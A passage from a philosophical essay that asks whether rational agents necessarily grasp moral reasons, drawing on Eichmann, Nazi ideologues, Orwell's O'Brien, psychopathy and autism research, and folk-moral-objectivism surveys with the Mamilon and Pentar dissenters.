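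In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt granted that Eichmann's definition of Kant's categorical imperative was roughly correct, but thought he was unable to think from anybody else's standpoint. In her view, he had replaced Kant's practical reason with Hitler's will as the source of the law, and kept only the idea that a law is a law and allows no exceptions. *Eichmann, Arendt and Freud in Jerusalem* explains that this is why she said he had distorted the imperative without quite abandoning it. Yet Arendt reports that he did make a few exceptions: he helped a half-Jewish cousin, and a Jewish couple in Vienna for whom his uncle had intervened. Like Huck Finn, he regarded his own mercy as a lapse. It still embarrassed him at the trial, where he said he had confessed it to his superiors.

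Bettina Stangneth, a philosopher who wrote her dissertation on Kant, disputes this picture in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*. According to Faille (2015), who reviewed the book, she argues that Eichmann could think abstractly and had considered Kant's philosophy and rejected it as too international and not German enough. Her main evidence comes from his years in hiding in Argentina, where the Dutch journalist and former SS man Willem Sassen recorded long interviews with him. In one from 1957, Eichmann said that the only thing wrong with the Holocaust was that the Nazis had not finished it, and that finishing it would have fulfilled a duty to "our blood and our people". *More Than You Want To Know* quotes Stangneth as explaining that Eichmann took conscience to be the morality of the fatherland within a person, which he also called "the voice of the blood".

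Eichmann was speaking to fellow Nazis, so he may have been boasting. But Sassen wanted him to deny the Holocaust, and he refused. That makes the tapes more believable than his testimony in Jerusalem, where lying would have helped him.

Arendt's defenders reply that a person can be able to reason and still be what she called thoughtless. Crooked Timber's *The Arendt Wars Continue* (2014) takes an example from Stangneth's own book. Remembering his escape from Europe by ship in 1950, Eichmann marvelled that once it had been the Jews, and now it was Eichmann. He could see that he and they had both been hunted, but the comparison only made him sorry for himself. It seems he could imagine their position, at least enough to compare it with his own, but he did not treat their fear as counting against what he had done to them.

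In the text reproduced in Nizkor's *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, the judges asked whether Eichmann's orders troubled his conscience, whether he carried them out with the indifference of an automaton, or whether he identified with them in his heart. They decided that he identified with them, and the Sassen tapes support this. He understood Kant's principle well enough to recite it. If the judges were right, he thought that Jews fell outside the duties that mattered, rather than seeing the principle's force and failing to live up to it.

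### Were intelligent people less likely to join?

Eichmann may not have been especially clever, but some of the other leading Nazis were. Gustave Gilbert, the American prison psychologist at Nuremberg, gave intelligence tests to 21 of the defendants in 1945 and published the scores in *Nuremberg Diary* (1947). Their average IQ was 128, against 100 for the general population. Hjalmar Schacht, who had run the central bank, had the highest score, 143, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Julius Streicher, who published the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, had the lowest, 106.

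These scores show that highly intelligent people could take a leading part in the Nazi state, but not whether intelligence made anyone more or less likely to become a Nazi. Ministers, admirals and bankers in any country would probably do well on such a test, because people of low ability seldom rise so far. Gilbert also never tested the able Germans who had refused to serve. Not all the defendants were ideologues. Schacht spent the last months of the war in a concentration camp, and the court acquitted him.

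Comparing whole groups is more informative. In a blog post, *Nazi philosophers* (2010), Eric Schwitzgebel asked whether studying ethics had protected German philosophers from Nazism. He reports his results in a later book, *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*. Of the 179 philosophers he counted as qualified to teach at German universities in 1932, 58 (32 percent) joined the Nazi party, the SA or the SS. Estimates for German professors as a whole run from 21 to 25 percent. At least 30 of the philosophers joined the SA or SS or worked with the racial theorist Alfred Rosenberg. In 1935, the leading Kant journal announced that its new Nazi programme was in the true spirit of Kantian philosophy.

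A philosopher who joined may not have believed any of it, since membership could help a career, but nobody had to join to keep a job. Among the 157 philosophers who weren't Jewish, 37 percent joined, the regime severely punished another 30 percent, who had not joined, and the remaining third neither joined nor got into serious trouble. Schwitzgebel concludes only that philosophers weren't noticeably less keen on Nazism than other professors. He doesn't conclude that they were keener, because they may have been under different pressure. They may also have been more likely to resist, and the Nazis executed one of them for it, but he found no figures for other disciplines that would settle this.

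This is fairly good evidence that expertise in moral argument gave little protection. It is weaker evidence about the grasp claim, because an opportunist who joined for a promotion may have seen clearly what was wrong with the party. His case would be relevant to the motive claim instead.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that the most brilliant people did better, pointing out that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis (reported in Dung 2024, *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*). The exception usually cited is Werner Heisenberg, who never joined the party but worked on the regime's nuclear programme. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, are clearer exceptions because they campaigned for a "German physics" free of Jewish influence.

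Aaronson may be right about the numbers, but insight isn't the only explanation for them. Many of Germany's best scientists were Jewish or had Jewish wives, so the Nazis would not have accepted them as supporters, and in 1933 a new law drove them out of the universities. Albert Einstein didn't need unusual moral understanding to oppose a movement that wanted him dead. Famous physicists could also find work abroad far more easily than schoolteachers or specialists in German philosophy could. A test of Aaronson's idea would have to compare brilliant and ordinary scientists who weren't Jewish and had the same chance to leave. Erwin Schrödinger would count in its favour, because he gave up his chair in Berlin in 1933 although nobody was forcing him out, but Pascual Jordan, who helped to found quantum mechanics, joined both the party and the SA.

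### What changed Melita Maschmann's mind

People who leave a movement may teach us more than those who stay, since something must have changed. Melita Maschmann joined the girls' branch of the Hitler Youth in 1933, when she was fifteen, and rose to a senior post in its press office. Her memoir, *Account Rendered*, published in German in 1963, is written as a letter to a Jewish girl she had known at school.

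Maschmann had feelings that could have warned her. On the morning after the pogrom of November 1938, she saw the wreckage in Berlin and knew for a moment that something terrible had happened. Then she told herself that the Jews were enemies of the new Germany and had now learned what that meant. Later, in occupied Poland, the children in a ghetto brought a lump to her throat, but she told herself that driving out the Jews was a sad necessity if the region was to become German. She gradually got better at switching such feelings off. When she blamed the Jews for the world's misery, she writes, she was thinking of a bogeyman called "the Jew", not of her friend or the Jewish neighbours she knew.

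Germany lost the war, and she heard reports of the extermination. For a long time she refused to believe them, and it took her years to break with Nazism. New facts were important, but they weren't enough while she could dismiss them as enemy propaganda. She had already felt pity in the ghetto, so she doesn't seem to have acquired a new capacity for it. She probably lost the arguments that had overruled her pity. Once there was no German province in the east to build, she could no longer tell herself that the children's misery was necessary to build it. This fits Bennett's view that principles and sympathies can correct each other, though in her case the correction came far too late to help anyone.

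Relying heavily on one memoir is risky. Maschmann was writing almost twenty years after the war, and she had good reason to remember herself as someone who had once felt pity. Defeat also took away her career, her comrades and any advantage in believing at the same time as it brought new facts. Hans and Sophie Scholl are better evidence that people could change their minds without a defeat. They too had been eager members of the Hitler Youth, but by the summer of 1942, with Germany still advancing in Russia, Hans was writing leaflets against the regime. Sophie joined him, and the Nazis beheaded them both the following February.

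### False beliefs and different values

Maschmann and Himmler were both wrong about the facts. Himmler told his officers that if the Jews were still living in Germany's cities, they would be working as secret saboteurs and the war would be going as badly as in 1916 and 1917. Two days later, he told a meeting of regional party leaders that the SS had to kill the Jewish children too, because otherwise they would grow up to take revenge on German children. The National WWII Museum's account shows that he presented this as a painful duty. But people who value every child's life equally can believe in self-defence, so we can learn little from his excuse about how his basic values differed from theirs. The main limit on using real ideologues as evidence is that they almost never had the true beliefs that thin rationality requires. Even the worst of them therefore can't show that a thinly rational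 agent could fail to see why murder is wrong.

Blaming everything on false beliefs would be too generous, however. Most people who feared that a small child might seek revenge in twenty years would still not kill the child. The beliefs were also convenient. Millions of Germans knew a Jew who was no threat to anyone, and Himmler mocked this as weakness when he could have taken it as evidence against his beliefs.

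Some Nazi beliefs only looked factual. In *The Nazi Conscience*, Koonz quotes the political theorist Carl Schmitt, who wrote in 1933 that not every being with a human face is human. Biologists could not have tested this claim. Schmitt knew that Jews could talk, reason and feel pain, and he was mostly saying whose lives counted.

Himmler's remarks about an anti-tank ditch come closer to isolating a difference in values. In the Posen speech, he says that if 10,000 Russian women die of exhaustion digging the ditch, he cares only whether it gets finished. If an officer objected that it is inhuman to work women and children to death, Himmler says he would call him a murderer of his own blood, because German soldiers will die if the ditch isn't dug. He may well have been right that soldiers would die. He doesn't claim that the women are plotting against Germany or that they feel no pain. He promises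 not to be rough with these "human animals" when it isn't necessary, so their suffering matters a little to him, but less than almost any German purpose. However, he also believed in a racial hierarchy that had no basis in biology, and nobody can know what he would have thought without that belief.

### O'Brien

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), O'Brien, a senior official of the ruling Party, tortures Winston Smith, a minor official, without the excuse of serving a better future. He often knows what Winston is about to say, and he knows that Winston fears rats more than anything else in the world. Winston comes to feel that O'Brien's mind contains his own. O'Brien tells him that the Nazis and the Russian Communists pretended, and perhaps even believed, that they had seized power reluctantly and for the sake of a better future, whereas the Party wants power for its own sake.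 He says that you have power over a man only when you make him suffer, because otherwise you can't be sure that he is obeying your will and not his own.

O'Brien is therefore closer to Caligula than to Himmler. He doesn't believe Winston is dangerous and isn't sacrificing him for anyone's benefit. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), the philosopher Richard Rorty took O'Brien as a warning that intelligence, imagination and a taste for beauty can serve cruelty as easily as kindness.

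But O'Brien isn't thinly rational. He claims that he could float off the floor like a soap bubble if the Party wished it, that the stars are a few kilometres away, and that two and two make five when the Party says so. He half knows that some of this is false, and has trained himself to believe it anyway. According to the summary in *True Colors, Time After Time* (Carruth, Haanila and colleagues, 2024), Sami Pihlström uses him to argue that we can't make sense of our lives or remain sane without the concept of truth. O'Brien does care about the truth when dealing with his prisoner, Winston. He has to know when Winston is lying, how much pain he can stand and what he dreads, and O'Brien's theories about the stars never interfere with this.

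Without his theories, the torturer O'Brien would be another coherent eccentric, and a reader could again doubt that anyone could really be like that. Orwell doesn't help with those doubts, because he never shows O'Brien's thoughts from the inside. The judgment that O'Brien understands Winston completely is Winston's own, made while he is strapped to a bed and desperate to be understood.

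## People with reduced sympathy or perspective-taking: psychopathy and autism

Orwell's O'Brien understands Winston's thoughts and feels nothing for him, but he is a fictional character. Researchers can question real people who seem to have reduced sympathy or reduced perspective-taking, but not both. Clinicians describe people with psychopathy as callous and feeling little guilt, but often able to work out what others want well enough to deceive them. Many autistic people have trouble working out what others think, but seem to care about other people. Neither condition involves false beliefs like Himmler's, so these cases avoid the main problem with using ideologues as evidence.

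If people with very little sympathy still see why suffering counts against an act, moral understanding doesn't require much sympathy. If they can't see this, and nothing else about them explains why, moral understanding may well depend on sympathy. It is hard to find out what they see, because someone who can only predict which acts people judge wrong can give the same answers as someone who sees why those acts are wrong.

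### Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

The best-known test is the *moral/conventional task*, which psychologists developed for children. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, list the eight stories that several studies have used. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, smashes the school piano or takes someone's bag. In the four conventional ones, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the room without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. After each story the researcher asks four questions:

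1. Is it OK to do this?
2. How bad is it, from 1 to 10?
3. Why is it bad?
4. If the teacher said that anybody could do it, would it be OK?

From the age of about three, most children say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine. Blair, Marsh and colleagues report in *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality* that children also usually rate moral offences such as hitting as worse, and explain them by mentioning the victim rather than the rule. The psychologist Judith Smetana tried the task with an invented offence called "dool". Her participants treated dool like hitting when it had made another child cry, and like talking in class when the teacher had told the child off for it. Nobody had told them what to think about dool, so they weren't simply repeating an adult's verdict, though they could have been following a crude rule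 about crying.

The fourth question is an imperfect test of moral understanding. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that boxers can waive their right not to be punched, so permission sometimes matters even when people get hurt. Pinching someone has a victim but is less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. A believer who thinks acts are wrong because God forbids them would say that morality depends on authority. Someone could therefore fail the task because they hold an unusual theory of morality.

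### Blair's patients

In "A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality" (1995), James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in British high-security psychiatric hospitals. He expected the psychopathic patients to treat hitting like talking in class, as something wrong only because a rule forbids it. They did distinguish the two less than the other patients did, but because they treated talking in class more like hitting, tending to say it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was bad.

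Blair suspected that the patients were trying to look reformed. A patient who hopes to be released but can't tell which rules a teacher may suspend will find it safest to say that none may be suspended. But Levy notes that the patients could also have given these answers because they regarded every rule as a moral one.

Their explanations are more revealing. These patients talked about the victims less than the others did, even though a patient who wanted to impress the staff had every reason to mention them. Perhaps the victims didn't come to mind, which would suggest weak evaluative grasp. Or perhaps the patients didn't realise that mentioning victims would make a good impression, in which case even their predictive grasp was poor. With ten people in each group, though, a few unusual patients could have produced much of the result.

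Blair explained the failure by proposing that most people have a mechanism that makes signs of distress unpleasant to witness. If a small child hits another child and makes them cry, the crying upsets the first child, and after a few such episodes the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant too. Blair suggested that in psychopathy the crying has little effect, so the child never forms this association and instead learns "don't hit" in the same way as "don't talk".

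Shaun Nichols objected that Blair's account is incomplete. Earthquakes cause great distress, and people find them terrible without thinking them morally wrong. A child who only found distress unpleasant might learn to avoid hitting and still lack the idea that hitting is wrong. So even if Blair is right that moral development normally begins with a response to distress, moral understanding must involve more than sympathy. Blair and colleagues accept that a fuller account of moral judgment has to address the point about natural disasters.

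### Telling people how many answers are right

Blair's patients may have upheld every rule to impress the staff. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, used a format that should prevent this. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of offences, told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of any rule, and asked them to say which half. Anyone who put every offence in the same category would get half the answers wrong, so the prisoners had nothing to gain by looking strict.

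A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but IQ and some of the separate traits that make up the psychopathy score did help to explain performance. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

This is a real challenge to Blair's finding, but the new format also changed the question. Blair asked his patients whether *they* thought an act would be wrong without the rule. Levy argues that a prisoner who knows that half the answers are already fixed is working out what most people think. The instructions also helped by telling the prisoners how many offences belonged in each group. Similarly, a learner of French who knows that half the nouns on a list are feminine can sort them quite well by their endings, without seeing anything feminine in the things they name.

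The forced-choice task measures how well people predict others' moral judgments, and psychopathic prisoners seem to do this about as well as other prisoners. Levy adds that the prisoners with the most impaired emotional responses did somewhat worse, even though total psychopathy scores made no difference. He thinks that when people run out of clues about what others would say, they have to use their own judgment, and that a lack of feeling then affects their answers. His explanation is plausible, but the study wasn't designed to test it.

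Blair's original task doesn't isolate participants' understanding of value either. They are supposed to give their own views, but they can always repeat what they have heard other people say.

Dolan and Fullam used Blair's stories with 115 boys, mostly in their mid-teens, in secure care or young offender institutions in north-west England. Staff could not see the boys' answers. Before anyone mentioned the teacher's permission, boys with high psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional offences as well as the other boys did. Compared with low scorers, they tended to find both kinds more acceptable and the conventional ones less serious. Once the teacher gave permission, high scorers distinguished the two kinds less well than medium scorers did. Dolan and Fullam call this a partial replication.

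Unlike Blair's patients, these boys did not uphold every rule, which fits his suspicion that the patients were answering to please the staff. But teenagers may have their own reasons for sounding tough. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that young offenders show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with psychopathic traits do. It suggests that the adults' reasoning may have matured, or that they may just have become better at giving acceptable answers. Either change would raise an adult's score, but only more mature reasoning would improve his evaluative grasp.

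### Small correlations

Most research on psychopathy and moral judgment has used other tests. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016; in print 2018) is a meta-analysis of 27 samples, totaling 4,376 people, that covered two kinds of test. In sacrificial dilemmas, participants judge whether to harm one person to save several, for example by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train. In tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, they judge which considerations matter most in a case such as stealing a drug to save one's dying wife.

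The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.22, so psychopathy accounts for about two percent of the variation in answers. The true figure may be smaller, because published studies averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance. A separate analysis covered nine samples and 4,294 people who filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate how relevant various concerns are to their moral judgments.

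| Test | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 0.16 (more willing to harm one to save several) |
| Kohlberg-style reasoning | 0.10 (less advanced reasoning; not statistically significant) |
| Foundations: harm | −0.26 |
| Foundations: fairness | −0.17 |
| Foundations: purity | −0.15 |
| Foundations: authority | −0.14 |
| Foundations: loyalty | −0.07 (not statistically significant) |

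Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopathic people may understand morality better than many laypeople and clinicians assume. Their results are evidence against the idea that such people are morally blind. They are weaker evidence on whether sympathy is necessary, because the main analysis counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a moral deficit, and many moral philosophers would make the same choice. Someone may choose to push a man off a bridge to save five people on the track because he cares about the five, or because he doesn't much mind pushing the man, and we can't tell which from his answer.

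The questionnaire is more relevant here because it measures what counts for people. Harm shows the largest effect in the table, though not significantly larger than the effects for the other concerns. Marshall and colleagues treat the answers as preferences rather than deficits, like a taste for sweet or salty food. That is sensible for psychologists who don't want to take sides. But someone who thinks every rational agent can see the weight of moral reasons can't accept the comparison, because on that view a person who gives harm too little weight is mistaken. Even so, a correlation of −0.26 indicates somewhat less concern about harm, not a complete lack of it.

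### Their own view, or everyone else's?

Later researchers disagree about how much psychopathy impairs moral judgment. Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths concluded in a 2020 review that there was no consistent, well-replicated evidence of impairment. But the dilemma studies they covered had the same problem as the footbridge case, in that they couldn't show why people chose to sacrifice someone. Newer studies vary whether the act does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. Researchers can then separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms, and a general reluctance to act. A preregistered study of 443 people, *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, used this method and found that people with more psychopathic traits were noticeably less responsive to moral norms. They may push the man because they give less weight to the rule against killing, not because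 they care more about the five.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes another study, in which researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic traits only impaired knowledge of social standards, they should have affected both sets of answers equally. If they only changed people's own standards, the answers about society should have been normal. The results suggested that the traits did both. This is one of the few designs that deliberately separate evaluative from predictive grasp. An unusual personal standard might still come from either failing to see why a norm matters or seeing why and disagreeing.

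Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgments about frightening someone but hardly affected their judgments about physically hurting someone. One possible reason is that adults often tell children not to hit but seldom explain what is wrong with a veiled threat. People with psychopathy are also often fearless themselves, so the result fits the view that it is hard to appreciate a kind of suffering one can't re-create. It falls far short of showing that anyone who fully appreciated such suffering would want to prevent it.

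The most relevant question for the motive claim is whether people who judge normally are moved by their judgments. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked French students both what was acceptable and what they would do. Students with more psychopathic traits differed from the others only in what they said they would do. In this respect they resemble the amoralist. But a student could have answered "Is it acceptable?" by reporting what other people think, without sharing their view. Levy doubts that psychopathic people in general believe the moral judgments they voice. He predicts that they would admit this if they were asked the right questions and had nothing to gain from making a good impression.

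### Who counts as psychopathic?

These studies cover different kinds of people. In prisons, researchers usually rely on the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which a trained assessor fills in after interviewing the person and reviewing their records. Sinnott-Armstrong explains in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that it covers traits such as superficial charm, pathological lying, manipulativeness and impulsivity, as well as a history of varied crimes. Two prisoners can therefore get the same total, one mainly because he is cold and the other mainly because he is reckless and has a long record. Only the first is a good test of whether moral understanding needs sympathy.

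Total checklist scores may also hide real effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that the checklist's four groups of traits were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, which could help explain why studies that used only the total had conflicting results.

Most people in the meta-analysis were students and members of the public who filled in questionnaires about themselves, and few of them would have met a clinical threshold. Psychopathy also involves lying, so self-reports of it may be unreliable. Prison samples are biased in the other direction. They include only people who were caught, many of whom have histories of violence, drug use or poor schooling, and they leave out anyone who feels little for others but finds it easy to obey the law.

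### Do psychopathic people reason well?

In "How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism" (2002), Nichols used Blair's findings against the psychological view that moral judgments come from reason. He argued that psychopathic people have trouble with moral judgment although their intelligence is normal. He also argued that poor perspective-taking cannot explain the trouble, because psychopathic people are fairly good at it, while autistic children who do badly on tests of it still pass the moral/conventional task. He concluded that psychopathic people have this trouble because they lack an emotional response to other people's suffering.

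His argument depends on Blair's result being sound, and it loses its main premise if psychopathic people turn out to have no trouble with moral judgment. They would then look more like amoralists who understand morality but don't care about it, and would threaten the motive claim instead. Zarpentine mentions psychopathic people as the usual modern examples of the rational amoralist. In either case, they are a problem for rationalists only if they reason well.

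Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopathic people's practical reasoning is impaired, so rationalists can explain their moral failings as well as anyone who appeals to feelings. A 1987 experiment by Joseph Newman and colleagues shows the sort of impairment that could matter. Prisoners played a card game in which the odds started out good and grew steadily worse. Psychopathic prisoners kept playing, and losing money, long after most of the others had stopped. When everyone had to wait five seconds and look at their results after each card, the psychopathic prisoners stopped at about the same point as the others.

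If Maibom is right, psychopathic people aren't real versions of Caligula, because they fall short of even thin rationality. But it isn't obvious that this failing explains their indifference to others. Plenty of impulsive people gamble away their wages but are distraught when they hurt somebody, and a careful, patient person without sympathy is at least imaginable. Zavaliy (2012) presses both points in *On Rational Amoralists*, arguing that calling psychopaths irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at pursuing one's own ends, some psychopaths aren't irrational. If it means unresponsive to moral reasons, psychopaths are irrational by definition, and calling them so doesn't explain their indifference.

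Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks rationalists should concede that psychopaths' deficit is emotional and argue that emotions are part of how people respond to reasons. He draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients who had damage to the front of the brain. Some could discuss a practical problem intelligently but then made ruinous choices in their own lives, apparently because the options no longer felt good or bad to them. This is a better defence of rationalism than Maibom's, since it doesn't require every callous person to be bad at planning. However, it doesn't support the idea that intelligence is enough. If responding properly to reasons requires emotion, a being with none could be superb at calculation and still miss the reasons that matter, and the grasp claim would fail for agents that are rational only in the thin sense.

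### Kennett on autism

Kennett (2006), in "Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?", replies that rationalism is compatible with the evidence Nichols cites. In an earlier paper, "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), she had used autism to argue that Kant was closer to the truth than Hume. If moral concern grew out of empathy, she reasoned, autistic people would be as amoral as psychopaths, but many are unusually conscientious. They may have to reason explicitly about what other people feel, but they care about doing the right thing and look for principles to work out what it is. Kennett thinks this concern to act on reasons is what makes someone a moral agent, and that psychopaths lack it.

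Her argument works only if "empathy" means the same thing in both conditions. Psychopathic people mainly lack sympathy, whereas the usual finding about autism concerns perspective-taking. Conscientious autistic people show that a person can be moral with weak perspective-taking, but if their sympathy is normal, they are not evidence about whether morality requires sympathy.

Many autistic people seem to care about other people's feelings. Blair measured how much autistic children sweat when they see pictures of people in distress, and found a response much like other children's. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies had little trouble working out what others thought but cared less about other people's feelings, while the autistic boys showed roughly the reverse pattern. One of Kennett's own examples,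 the animal scientist Temple Grandin, describes learning social rules by observation, but she also spent much of her career redesigning slaughterhouses so that the cattle would be less frightened. That work is hard to explain as concern for reasons without concern for the cattle.

A story by the autism researcher Margaret Dewey, which Blair and colleagues retell, illustrates the same contrast. A man in a park hears a stranger's baby crying and looks inside its nappy in case something is hurting it. Most people find this deeply inappropriate, because they imagine the parent coming back. Autistic people often have difficulty seeing the problem. They notice the baby's distress, which is why the man went over, but miss how he will look to the parent.

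The perspective-taking deficit is also less uniform than early studies suggested. Many autistic adults pass the standard tests, and the sociologist Damian Milton has argued that autistic and non-autistic people are equally bad at reading each other. Some autistic people report weak emotional responses to others, but several studies link this to alexithymia, a difficulty identifying one's own emotions that is common in autism but can occur without it.

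Kennett's argument would be stronger if it relied on individuals rather than on the diagnosis. Suppose a woman feels almost nothing when a shop assistant looks upset, but walks back half a mile to return the extra change he gave her by mistake, because it isn't hers and she would expect him to do the same. Such people probably exist, autistic and otherwise. She resembles Kant's cold but upright man, and she counts against the claim that each moral act needs a pang of sympathy. But we would need to know what she felt as a child to show that she could have become like this without any sympathy at all.

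### Borrowed distinctions

The same problem affects every study of psychopathy. Even very callous people feel pain and anger, and most still respond to other people's distress, though less than usual. They also grew up among people with ordinary feelings, who repeatedly told them which acts were cruel and asked how they would like to be treated that way.

A colour-blind driver can obey traffic lights perfectly by learning that the top light means stop, but he relies on an arrangement made by people who can see red. A psychopathic prisoner who correctly distinguishes moral offences from breaches of convention may likewise have learned the distinction from others, or he may see for himself why hitting is worse than talking in class. An alien species with no sympathy would have nobody to learn the distinction from. The nearest human comparison would be a community in which nobody had ever felt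 sympathy for anyone else, and no such community exists to study.

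## Experiments and surveys on what people believe

Nobody can study a real community whose members lack sympathy, so philosophers often appeal to what most people would say about an imagined one. Horgan and Timmons, for example, expect readers to agree that people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth really disagree. Researchers can check such claims by asking people.

Many arguments depend on whether ordinary people take morality to be objective. *Aspects of Folk Morality* (Sarkissian 2016) quotes several philosophers who think they do. Michael Smith calls it a platitude that if one person says an act is right and another says it isn't, at most one of their judgments is true. J. L. Mackie agreed that ordinary people claim this kind of objectivity when they make moral judgments, but thought the claim was false. If they make no such claim, Mackie has no common error to expose, and realists can't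 argue that their theory is the one that fits common sense.

Surveys cannot show whether the animals' agony gives the being at the pump a reason to stop.

### Sam, the Mamilons and the Pentars

Early studies suggested that most people are objectivists. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) told participants that someone else in the study disagreed with them about a moral issue, and in 70 percent of the answers, participants said the other person was surely mistaken. But the other person was much like the participants. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, compare this to asking about the seasons. If one American says that January is a winter month and another says it isn't, most people will think one of them is wrong, but they may change their minds on learning that one of the two lives in Australia.

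The researchers gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York two short stories. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. A classmate thinks the act is wrong, and someone else thinks it is permissible. Depending on the version, the dissenter was one of these:

- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college
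- a Mamilon, from an invented Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture
- a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe

Students rated how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of over two points, so a fair number of students must have thought that the Pentar or the classmate was wrong.

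The paper's five other studies test possible explanations. American students might think it rude to criticise other cultures, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 students in Singapore. They found the same pattern, but it was much weaker and only just statistically significant. In a third study, 61 students in South Carolina judged all three dissenters side by side. People often remove a difference between their answers when they notice it and consider it a bias, but these students kept it, with averages of 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7.

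A fourth study, with 118 students, varied whether the killer and the stabber were American or Algerian. This made no overall difference, but the judge's identity still did. The students seem to have measured each judge's opinion against that judge's own standards, rather than applying the principle "when in Rome, do as the Romans do". Under that principle, a Mamilon who approves of a stabbing in South Carolina is mistaken, because the stabber should have followed local rules.

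The students might have said that anyone can be right about anything, even facts. To test this, the researchers asked 88 Duke University students about a Mamilon who disagreed with a classmate about either morals or facts. In the moral cases, a man robs the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, and a woman who has promised to take a friend's sick child to surgery goes shopping instead. In the factual cases, the Mamilon believes that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. The students' agreement that someone must be wrong averaged 3.3 for the moral cases and 5.5 for the factual cases.

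In the last study, 90 Duke students each answered one of two questions, either whether at least one belief must be incorrect or whether at least one judge must lack good reason for their belief. On the moral cases, students asked the first question tended to say no (2.9), while those asked the second leaned slightly towards yes (4.4). The pattern reversed on the factual cases, presumably because a Mamilon has had little chance to learn about Napoleon.

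This makes it less likely that the students were only making allowances for the Mamilon's evidence. It doesn't fully separate truth from blame, because a person can lack good reason for a belief and still not be at fault for holding it. The last two studies also left out the Pentars, so students who were talking about truth when they judged a Mamilon might have been excusing a Pentar as an alien that couldn't know any better.

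### Does the Pentar know that stabbing hurts?

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants imagined the Pentar judging a different act from the one the classmate had in mind. They repeated the experiment with 615 American adults recruited online, then asked what people had assumed. The averages were higher than before but fell in the same order:

| Sample | Fellow student | Mamilon | Pentar |
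|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, 223 students in New York | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, 61 students who saw all three | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sousa and colleagues, 615 American adults | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

Participants mostly assumed that the fellow student knew the victim didn't want to be hurt (5.7 out of 7). They were much less sure that the Pentar knew this (3.4), and they leaned towards thinking the Pentar believed the purpose of the killing was to make perfect pentagons (4.6). A participant who pictured the Pentar approving of a pentagon-making project wasn't necessarily saying that murder could be permissible.

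These assumptions explain only part of the pattern. The Pentar's average was 1.5 points below the fellow student's, and it was still 1.1 points below after the researchers adjusted for whether participants thought the dissenter knew that the victim minded and that Americans consider the act wrong.

So the researchers rewrote the stories. The child was now healthy, and the passer-by was innocent and stabbed against their will. The dissenter thought the act was not wrong "even if Americans think it is wrong", so participants could not read this as a mistake about American opinion. Participants could say that only the critic of the act was correct, that both the critic and the dissenter were, or that there was no truth of the matter. Of the 244 participants, 82 percent said only the critic was correct when the dissenter was another American student. That share fell to 74 percent for the Mamilon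 and 53 percent for the Pentar.

Their next study, with 238 people, is the most relevant to the being at the pump. It varied whether the Pentar could feel pleasure, pain, love and friendship, and whether it understood that being stabbed hurts humans and that this is why they don't want it.

| The Pentar | Only the human critic is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
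| feels and understands | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| understands but does not feel | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| neither feels nor understands | 48% | 34% | 18% |

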